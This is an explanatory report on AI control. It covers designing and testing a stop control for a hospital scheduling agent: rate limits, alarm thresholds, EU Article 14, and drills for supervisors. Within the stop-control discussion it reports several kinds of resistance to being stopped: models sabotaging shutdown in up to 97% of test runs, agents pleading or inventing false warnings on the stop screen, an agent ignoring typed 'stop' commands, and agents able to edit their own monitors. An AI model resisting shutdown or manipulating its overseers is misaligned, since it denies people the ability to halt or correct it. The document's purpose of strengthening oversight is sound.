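The agent's rate limit is L ÷ T, where L is the loss the organisation can tolerate and T is the time within which 95% of stops are complete (the 95th percentile of total delay). Suppose the hospital can repair 50 wrong changes, and drills reduce T to 60 seconds. The agent may then make up to 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, changes a second. Even if every change after the warning is wrong, 95% of stops will keep the damage within 50 wrong changes.

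T has to include supervisors who never stop the agent. If they make up more than 5% of the total, the 95th percentile is the software's automatic time limit. With a time limit of 300 seconds, the allowed rate falls to one change every 6 seconds. The calculation also has to include the time before the warning, when the agent may already be doing damage. If the monitor takes 20 seconds to notice a fault, a T of 60 seconds becomes 80, and the allowed rate becomes about 0.63 changes a second.

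The cap should be 50 changes in any 60-second period, not 50 per calendar minute. A calendar-minute cap would let the agent make 100 changes within a few seconds, 50 at the end of one minute and 50 at the start of the next. The 60-second cap still lets the agent work in short bursts. Several agents doing the same job must share one cap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends ceilings on the number of subagents running at once and on how often they call other software. Those ceilings are useful, but a single call can change thousands of records, so the hospital should count changed appointments as well as calls.

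Limiting the agent's rate of changes slows its work. Moving 3,000 appointments takes 10 minutes at 5 changes a second and an hour at 0.83. The hospital can reduce this delay by limiting only the risky actions and letting the agent read records or draft changes at full speed.

It may also want to raise the limit as the agent proves reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements on the basis of an agent's record. But even after 1,000 changes without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by a standard statistical rule for events not yet observed. At 5 changes a second, that would mean a wrong change about every 67 seconds. The record is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave in new conditions, as the OpenClaw user found when she moved from a small test inbox to her real one.

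Irreversible actions need different treatment because even one may do too much harm. The software can delay each one before it takes effect, as some email programs do with sent messages. If the delay is at least as long as the time from the mistake to the completed stop, a person can still cancel the action. With 20 seconds to detect a fault and 60 to stop the agent, the hospital would hold messages to patients for 80 seconds. If 0.8% of the agent's changes were irreversible, about three would be waiting at any moment, few enough for a person to read.

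A hold fails if the stop control halts the agent but still lets the waiting actions go out on schedule. A hold also delays messages that are urgent and correct. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends explicitly assigning each kind of action to an oversight regime, and considering payments, deletions, permission changes and outside messages separately. The hospital might hold a routine text, send an urgent transfer at once, and require approval before deleting a record. Requiring approval only for actions like the deletion keeps requests rare enough for people to read.

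### Stopping automatically and restarting by hand

If the default-pause timer is set to zero, the agent stops as soon as the monitor raises an alarm, and a person decides only whether to restart it. The delay then includes only the time the software takes to detect the problem and halt the agent, because no one has to notice, understand, decide and act first.

Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that the harm is real, H the harm that stopping would avoid, and C the cost of a needless stop. If the agent keeps running, the expected loss is pH. If it stops, the hospital has wasted C whenever the alarm was false, which happens with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Stopping is better when:

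**pH > (1 − p)C**

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability that justifies a stop:

**p > C ÷ (C + H)**

H should be the harm avoided after subtracting the disruption that a justified stop causes. Suppose that H is 12 hours of repair work.

| Kind of stop | Assumed cost of a needless stop | Stop when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause cancellations only | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Pause everything, including urgent transfers | 4 hours | 25% |
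| Terminate the task and rebuild the schedule | 36 hours | 75% |

Pausing cancellations can therefore be right even when the alarm is almost certainly false. But people tend to ignore alarms that are rarely real, which is a strong argument for letting software make the first stop.

The second row of the table contains a hidden moral judgement. A delayed transfer is not really equivalent to four hours of clerical work, so someone has to decide how many lost appointments would be as bad. But the hospital can make that decision in a meeting with doctors present, so the supervisor no longer has to make it alone in a few seconds.

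Meeting the threshold also does not mean the agent is worth running. A monitor whose alarms are real 2% of the time passes the 1.4% test, but if it wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, it will stop a fast agent about every four seconds. Fifty needless pauses of 10 minutes each would take more than eight hours of staff time, and the agent would have done only about 200 seconds of work. The hospital should fix the monitor or use a slower agent.

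The best evidence for automatic stops comes from industry. Perez describes how chemical plants use sensors and shutdown valves that act when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, with relief valves and physical containment as backup. In software, Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. An AI monitor's judgments will be less certain than a plant's direct pressure measurements, because the monitor often has to infer from text whether an action is harmful.

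Automatic stops can also be attacked. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An agent that can edit its own monitor's settings creates a similar weakness without any attacker.

Stopping first can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not pass, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. This would have given the moderator time to judge, but left the user unable to talk to the chatbot when they might have needed it. The bill seems to have addressed part of this problem by barring operators from describing the pause as a punishment.

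After an agent has been stopped, its supervisor may restart it too early out of sympathy for the people it served. A restart should therefore require evidence that someone has found the fault, and it can proceed in stages, starting with a low rate limit. Similarly, after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the company trained a classifier to block the demonstrated way around the model's safeguards, then restored access in stages.

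### The stop control and the person who uses it

Perez cites an international machinery standard that requires an emergency stop to start with a single human action and override all other functions. An AI agent's pause should work the same way, without a confirmation prompt. Confirmation makes sense for termination, when the agent has already paused. In the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, about half the people who tried to switch off the robot needed more than one attempt. A one-press control mostly shortens the time to act, and its main drawback is accidental stops.

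Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalators' stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Accidentally pausing an AI agent rarely injures anyone, so there is less reason to hide its pause button.

The control must also work without the agent's cooperation, unlike the messages to OpenClaw. A model can act only through ordinary software that holds the passwords and connections, so Perez argues that an operator can revoke a credential or cut a connection whatever the model produces. Instructions are less reliable. In experiments he cites by Schlatter and colleagues, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's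 standing instructions. Those tests used 2025 models and contrived situations, and the rate was about 16% in a benchmark of more realistic tasks. Both rates are too high for a stop control that depends on the model's agreement.

Cutting one connection may not be enough, since the agent's program can retry or find another route. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an agent in charge of others pass its shutdown signal on to all of them. If that signal never arrives, the limited lifespan is the backup. The screen should then use the hospital's own records to show whether changes have stopped, because agent software can report that it has stopped while a command is still running.

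A good pause button does not help a supervisor who fears blame for pressing it. Perez uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a machine without having real control over it. By the threshold formula, if a needless pause would cause the supervisor as much trouble as a missed fault, she should, from her own point of view, wait until the alarm is more likely than not to be real. The hospital's threshold for the same pause is 1.4%. The hospital can bring the two thresholds closer by promising that nobody will suffer for a pause made in good faith, and by keeping that promise after an expensive false alarm.

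Gaube and colleagues add that organisations have to assign oversight explicitly and train people for it. Intervening requires someone who understands when to act and has the means to do so, and having only one of these can create an illusion of control. The hospital should name one person on each shift whose main job is watching the agent. It could also let one person stop the agent but require two to restart it, since a delay in restarting does less harm than a delay in stopping.

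### Keeping pleas off the stop screen

If the agent can write on the stop screen, it can slow the supervisor down with a plea, a teaser or a reproach, as the robots and companion chatbots did in experiments. The screen should therefore show facts that ordinary software can supply, such as how fast the agent is making changes, which patients have a half-finished booking, and what will happen to urgent transfers. The agent's message can go in the log for the supervisor to read later.

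Filtering out all of the system's messages would help the supervisor decide faster, but it could also remove true and important information. The message "Please don't stop me, I'm scared" contains little that the supervisor needs, but "A patient is between two wards, and I have not yet told the second ward" might help the supervisor save a life.

This is a good objection to deleting the message, but a weaker one to separating the factual claim from the appeal. The agent could report unfinished work in fixed fields, such as the patient, the next step and the time by which somebody must take it. The software would check these against the hospital's records and mark any claim it could not confirm. If pausing the agent would be dangerous, the warning has to appear before the supervisor does it. Most other information can appear after the pause, when the agent can no longer do damage while the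 supervisor reads.

The designers may still have left out the one field that matters in an unusual case, and an agent can put a false claim in a field as easily as in a sentence. A false claim such as "Stopping now will corrupt 4,000 records" may delay a supervisor more than any expression of fear. The supervisor should therefore be able to open the full message with one click, and a second person should read it if possible. Keeping the message also helps if the system turns out to have interests of its own, because someone can consider what it wrote without time pressure while the system's state remains intact.

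Lawmakers have begun to restrict similar messages from companion chatbots. Perez reports that Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid operators from making statements designed to discourage users from taking a break. These laws protect chatbot users and don't cover an agent that discourages its supervisor from stopping it.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for a stop function. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply a high-risk AI system in a form that lets the people overseeing it interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, and disregard or reverse its output. All these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

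The article leaves most of the design choices open. It sets no maximum time for the stop and does not specify whether the system should pause if nobody responds. Perez points out that nothing in the Act settles who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may resume. The Act also does not define a safe state, so a provider could argue that the hospital agent is safe once it makes no further changes, even if it has left a patient without an appointment.

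Article 14 mentions one psychological problem, automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), but not reluctance to stop a system. A supervisor could know that the agent is wrong and have a working stop button but still hesitate, and the article does not require the provider to consider that possibility.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

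| AI system | When the Article 14 duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as in education or the administration of justice | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

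For machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The same postponed part of the Act will require organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Providers and organisations using AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though under the amended text they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

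Many agents may never fall under Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because people build agents to work largely without human involvement. Before December 2027, or for agents outside the high-risk categories, an organisation that wants a reliable way to stop an agent will have to specify one in its own contracts and procedures.

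### When hesitation is valuable

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. But he was not certain, and he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. A Soviet counterattack could not have stopped missiles already in flight, so the harm it could avoid, H, was small compared with C, the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The threshold formula therefore puts the threshold for launching close to 100%, far above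 even odds, so his doubt was enough reason not to launch.

Several features of the situation gave Petrov time to doubt the alarm. Soviet missiles would launch only if people further up the chain of command ordered it, so inaction left them in their silos. A missile from the United States would take roughly half an hour to arrive, and radar would detect it before then, so he could expect better evidence. His job was to assess the warning, and other people had the authority to act on it. Without these conditions, the same doubts might have come too late to affect the outcome.

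People remember Petrov because he was right. If the attack had been real, his report of a false alarm would have used up some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. In a less famous case, another officer may have dismissed a true alarm. Petrov's case is therefore poor evidence that a person's instinct is more reliable than a machine's warning, but better evidence that people should have time for doubt before an irreversible act.

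A hospital supervisor watching a running agent is in nearly the opposite position from Petrov, because the agent keeps changing appointments while she hesitates, and a needless pause wastes ten minutes. His example gives her no reason to delay the pause. Once the agent has paused, she can check the records, ask a colleague and question the alarm for as long as staff can manage the urgent transfers by phone.

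## Testing whether people can stop the system in time

The hospital's rate limit, stop rules and pause button all rest on an assumption about how quickly supervisors will stop the agent. The hospital can test that assumption, but it has to decide what counts as "in time" before it sees any results. The limit follows from the harm it can tolerate:

**time limit = (L ÷ rate) − detection time**

L is again the number of wrong changes that the hospital can repair. If L is 50 and the agent makes 0.625 wrong changes a second, it reaches that limit in 80 seconds. The monitor takes 20 seconds to raise the alarm, which leaves 60 seconds for the supervisor and the software together. The clock should therefore stop when the last wrong change reaches the hospital's records, not when the supervisor presses the button.

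### Matched scenarios

To measure how much delay emotional conflict adds, the hospital needs scenarios with the same fault, alarm and records that differ only in the source of the conflict.

| Scenario | What happens | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fault | The agent wrongly cancels routine appointments and posts a neutral message | Pause |
| Moral conflict | Same fault and message, but a pause would delay two urgent transfers | Pause |
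| Plea | Same fault, but the agent begs to keep running in a message of the same length | Pause |
| False alarm | Same alarm, but the records show that patients asked for the cancellations | Leave it running |
| Harmful stop | A trivial fault while the agent is halfway through an urgent transfer | Let it finish the transfer, then pause |

The messages are equally long so that reading time doesn't distort the comparison. Doctors should agree on the right response to each scenario beforehand. Otherwise the hospital may count a supervisor as slow when she had a good reason to wait.

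The last two scenarios are included because a supervisor who pauses the agent at every alarm would get a perfect score on the first three. The hospital should report the share of real faults that supervisors stopped in time and the share of false alarms at which they stopped the agent. How many of these needless stops it can accept depends on how much harm they do, as in the threshold formula.

The test also needs a realistic mix of true and false alarms. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined 315 collision alerts from West African airspace and judged 313 of them false. Seven of the 26 controllers they surveyed said they simply silenced such alerts. If most alarms in the test were real, the hospital would learn little about supervisors who normally deal with mostly false ones. But if only 2% of the monitor's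 alarms are real, a self-contained test with 59 real faults would need about 2,950 alarms. It is more practical to mix the test alarms in with the ordinary ones over several months of shifts.

Supervisors should all get the same accurate briefing about the monitor. In *Training time estimation to improve alarm reactions*, 56 undergraduates reacted to alarms based largely on how reliable the experimenters said the alarms were. A careless remark such as "this one is usually right" could therefore change the results more than the emotional conflict does.

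### Why announced drills flatter people

The best evidence that announced drills make people look better prepared than they are comes from pilots. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises an experiment by Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published in 2013, in which 18 active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they had in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways. Geven's explanation is that routine drills don't give pilots practice in recognising the many forms an emergency can take.

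*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of surprise more directly. Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and then each faced the same stall twice. Before one, the researchers told the pilot that the stall would come as the aircraft crossed a landmark. Before the other, they said the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions, and just as the stall began, they asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles.

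The pilots took 2.02 seconds on average to make their first control input when they expected the stall and 4.12 seconds when they did not. The number who began by pushing the nose down, as the procedure requires, fell from 16 in the expected stall to 6 in the unexpected one. They probably responded more slowly to the unexpected stall partly because they had looked away at the sickness scale, but a hospital supervisor will often be looking elsewhere too.

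Surprise therefore added about as much time as the one to two seconds estimated for moral conflict. If the hospital warned its supervisors about the plain scenario but not the conflicted one, it could mistake the effect of surprise for the effect of conflict, so both scenarios have to be equally unexpected.

Surprised pilots also did badly in a larger study. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues briefed 45 airline pilots on stall recovery and then told them to expect an ordinary approach to an airport. Instead, a sudden 74-knot tailwind stalled the simulated aircraft. Fewer than a quarter of the pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure. No group flew the same approach with a warning, so the study doesn't show how many would have followed the procedure if they had expected the stall.

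Later work separates surprise (a mismatch with what someone expected) from startle (the jolt caused by something sudden and threatening). Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 pilots fly eight scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. Pilots took 49 milliseconds longer to sort the numbers for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale, and surprise had no separate effect.

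This experiment and the one by Landman and colleagues timed different things, so their results may not conflict, even though they seem to. Sorting numbers shows how much attention a person has to spare, but not how long she needs to work out that the situation has changed and that a different procedure applies.

Startle may matter more outside the simulator, where the danger is real. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a researcher citing earlier work said in a presentation that a strong startle could impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. An impairment that long would take up half the hospital's time limit, and a safe drill is unlikely to reproduce it.

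To hide the timing, the hospital can tell supervisors that drills will take place during the next three months, but not when they will happen or what will go wrong. It also has to remove accidental clues. Chen and colleagues ran some blocks of the number task with no emergency, so that pilots could not treat the task as a warning. Observers should likewise sit behind supervisors on ordinary days as well as drill days, or everyone will soon learn that an observer means a drill.

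Drills should not come soon after a visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people supervising a coding agent caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants in the study caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Feedback is good for training, but the hospital should withhold it until a supervisor has finished all her scenarios.

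The agent should also have been running uneventfully for a while before anyone needs to stop it. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks and did not have to watch them in real time. Results from short sessions may not apply to a supervisor six hours into a shift.

### What to record besides the time

Computer logs can time most of the stages.

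| Stage | What marks its end |
|---|---|
| Notice | First look at the warning, or first click on it |
| Understand | Last relevant record opened before the stop |
| Decide | First movement towards the stop control |
| Act | First press that works |
| Halt | Last change in the hospital's own records |

After the session, the supervisor can watch a recording and say when she understood the fault and when she decided, but people remember such moments imprecisely, so the boundary between the two stages is still a guess. The hospital can estimate the delay caused by emotional conflict without knowing that boundary. It can compare the total time from noticing to acting in matched scenarios, as long as it describes the result as covering both understanding and deciding.

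A long silence doesn't prove that someone has frozen, because they may be reading or thinking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

Other behaviour can reveal a problem that the total time hides:

- **Arguing with the agent.** A supervisor who types "Why are you doing this?" may still be trying to understand. If she types "Stop" three times, as the OpenClaw user in effect did, she has decided but is using a channel that doesn't work.
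- **Waiting for a colleague.** Asking for a second opinion is sensible after a pause and risky before one. The log should show when she picked up the phone.
- **Pressing a control that fails.** The clock should keep running, and the hospital should record a fault in the software as well as a late stop. One scenario should disable the main control on purpose, to find out whether supervisors know the backup.
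- **Silencing the alarm.** This stops the noise and leaves the agent running, but a careless log could record it as a response.
- **Asking the agent to check itself.** In *Looks Fine to Me*, evaluation never got beyond generic checks, such as this one or rerunning a supplied example, in 23 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect.

Asking supervisors how well they did won't uncover these problems. Participants in that study rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

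In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising an agent that uses a computer screen. The 22 participants worked through tasks on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator. They could pause a recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what Operator did.

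Tang and colleagues say that supervision reduced manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show a reduction in only ten. In four of the others, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without the agent, and in the remaining two, people supervising the agent avoided it less often. The comparison is with people working alone, so some of the improvement may be due to Operator, the most resistant of the agents the researchers had tested, rather than to human supervision.

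Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They tended to look only at the item or browser tab the agent had chosen, and they reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. A hospital supervisor trying to work out what the agent intends may likewise not notice that a patient's appointment has just disappeared.

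Participants mostly accepted the agent's choices until it did something unexpected, and then they often ended the task. This protected them even when they had not spotted the manipulation, but they lost nothing by skipping a task. In the hospital's false-alarm scenario, the same habit would lead to needless stops. The study did not measure response times, and people watching a recording have no running agent to stop, so it is more useful for deciding what to observe than for estimating how long an intervention takes.

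### Keeping the people who never act

Suppose ten supervisors face the conflicted scenario and the software ends each run after 300 seconds. Seven stop the agent, with total delays of 12, 15, 19, 24, 31, 42 and 75 seconds, and the other three never stop it. The average for the seven is 31 seconds, but it leaves out the people who never acted, as do the averages from the robot experiments.

The three missing times are censored observations, meaning each is known only to be longer than 300 seconds. A survival curve includes them by showing the share of runs in which the agent is still going at each moment.

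| Time after the alarm | Supervisors who have stopped the agent | Share of agents still running |
|---|---|---|
| 15 s | 2 | 80% |
| 30 s | 4 | 60% |
| 60 s | 6 | 40% |
| 75 s | 7 | 30% |
| 300 s | 7 | 30% |

Four of the ten people failed to stop the system within the 60-second limit. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 12% to 74%.

Counting is enough here because the hospital watched everyone for the full time. If some sessions end early, it needs the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares who keep waiting each time somebody stops the agent:

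**share still running = (1 − d₁ ÷ n₁) × (1 − d₂ ÷ n₂) × …**

At each stop, n is the number of supervisors under observation who have not yet acted, and d is the number who act at that moment. Suppose a real emergency on the ward had called away one of the three after 28 seconds. Four people have acted by then, so the share still running is 60%. Five remain under observation when the next person acts at 31 seconds, which reduces the share to 60% × 4/5 = 48%. Four remain when another person acts at 42 seconds, and the share falls to 48% × 3/4 = 36%.

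The method assumes that the interruption had nothing to do with how the person was coping. That is probably true of a ward emergency, but not of a supervisor leaving because the drill upsets her, since she may be someone who would have frozen. The hospital should also calculate the result with such withdrawals counted as failures.

To measure the delay from conflict in seconds, testers can count anyone who misses the deadline as taking 60 seconds. The average for the ten supervisors is then 38.3 seconds. If the same people averaged 30 seconds in the plain scenario, conflict would have added 8.3 seconds, counting only time up to the deadline. Half of them should take the conflicted version first, because practice makes people faster.

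### How many trials are enough

A test with ten supervisors can expose a serious problem, but even ten successes would be weak evidence that the arrangement works. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 95% of responses meet the time limit takes at least 59 independent trials, even if none fails. If the true success rate were 95%, the chance of every trial succeeding would first drop below 5% at 59 trials (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%).

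This standard is demanding because even a team with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. The hospital can allow for some chance failures by planning a longer test.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 99% team passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The team has to choose the row before the trials begin. If it plans 59 trials, fails one and then continues to 93, it has given itself a second chance that the calculation doesn't account for.

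Getting independent trials is harder than getting enough trials. Six supervisors who do ten trials each don't provide 60 independent results, because someone who freezes once may freeze every time. A hospital with 12 supervisors could test each of them once, but even 12 successes would only support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least about 78%. The hospital can report that limit and run the agent more slowly to allow for the uncertainty.

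The claim also applies only to the kind of trial tested. Casner's pilots responded correctly 18 out of 18 times to emergencies in their familiar form, which would support a success rate of at least 85% for those emergencies, but the same pilots then struggled with the unfamiliar ones. All 59 trials should therefore be unexpected and involve emotional conflict, and plain scenarios and false alarms should be counted separately.

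### Distressing people in drills

A realistic drill deceives people and may upset them. Landman and colleagues and Chen and colleagues obtained ethics approval and consent for their experiments, and Chen's team explained every simulated event afterwards. Supervisors can genuinely consent to a hidden drill if they agree in advance to the kinds of event they may face, without knowing the date. Consent is less free in a workplace than in a laboratory, because an employee may fear that refusing would look bad. Someone other than her manager should handle refusals, and the hospital should publish how many there were, since the people who decline may be those most affected by emotional conflict.

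Testers can hide the timing of a drill without frightening anyone. In the experiment by Landman and colleagues, pilots' surprise ratings rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10 when they did not expect the stall, but their anxiety rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, an increase that could be due to chance. Unannounced drills should therefore let testers measure most of what announced drills miss without causing much distress.

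Simulating the moral conflict is more troubling, because the drill works best if the supervisor believes that real patients will suffer. Letting her believe, even for a minute, that she has delayed a dying patient's transfer could harm her and make her distrust the next alarm. The hospital can run the drill on a copy of the system with invented patients, have a colleague watch the real agent, and stop at once if she asks. But she may then guess that it is a drill and feel less torn than she would in a real case.

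Frequent drills create their own cry-wolf effect, since a supervisor who suspects a drill may respond slowly to a real alarm. It helps to keep drills rare and to have a rule that everyone pauses the agent before asking whether the alarm was a drill. Individual results should not affect anyone's pay or job. If they did, supervisors would learn to stop the agent at every alarm out of fear of the test, and the hospital would not learn how they would otherwise respond.
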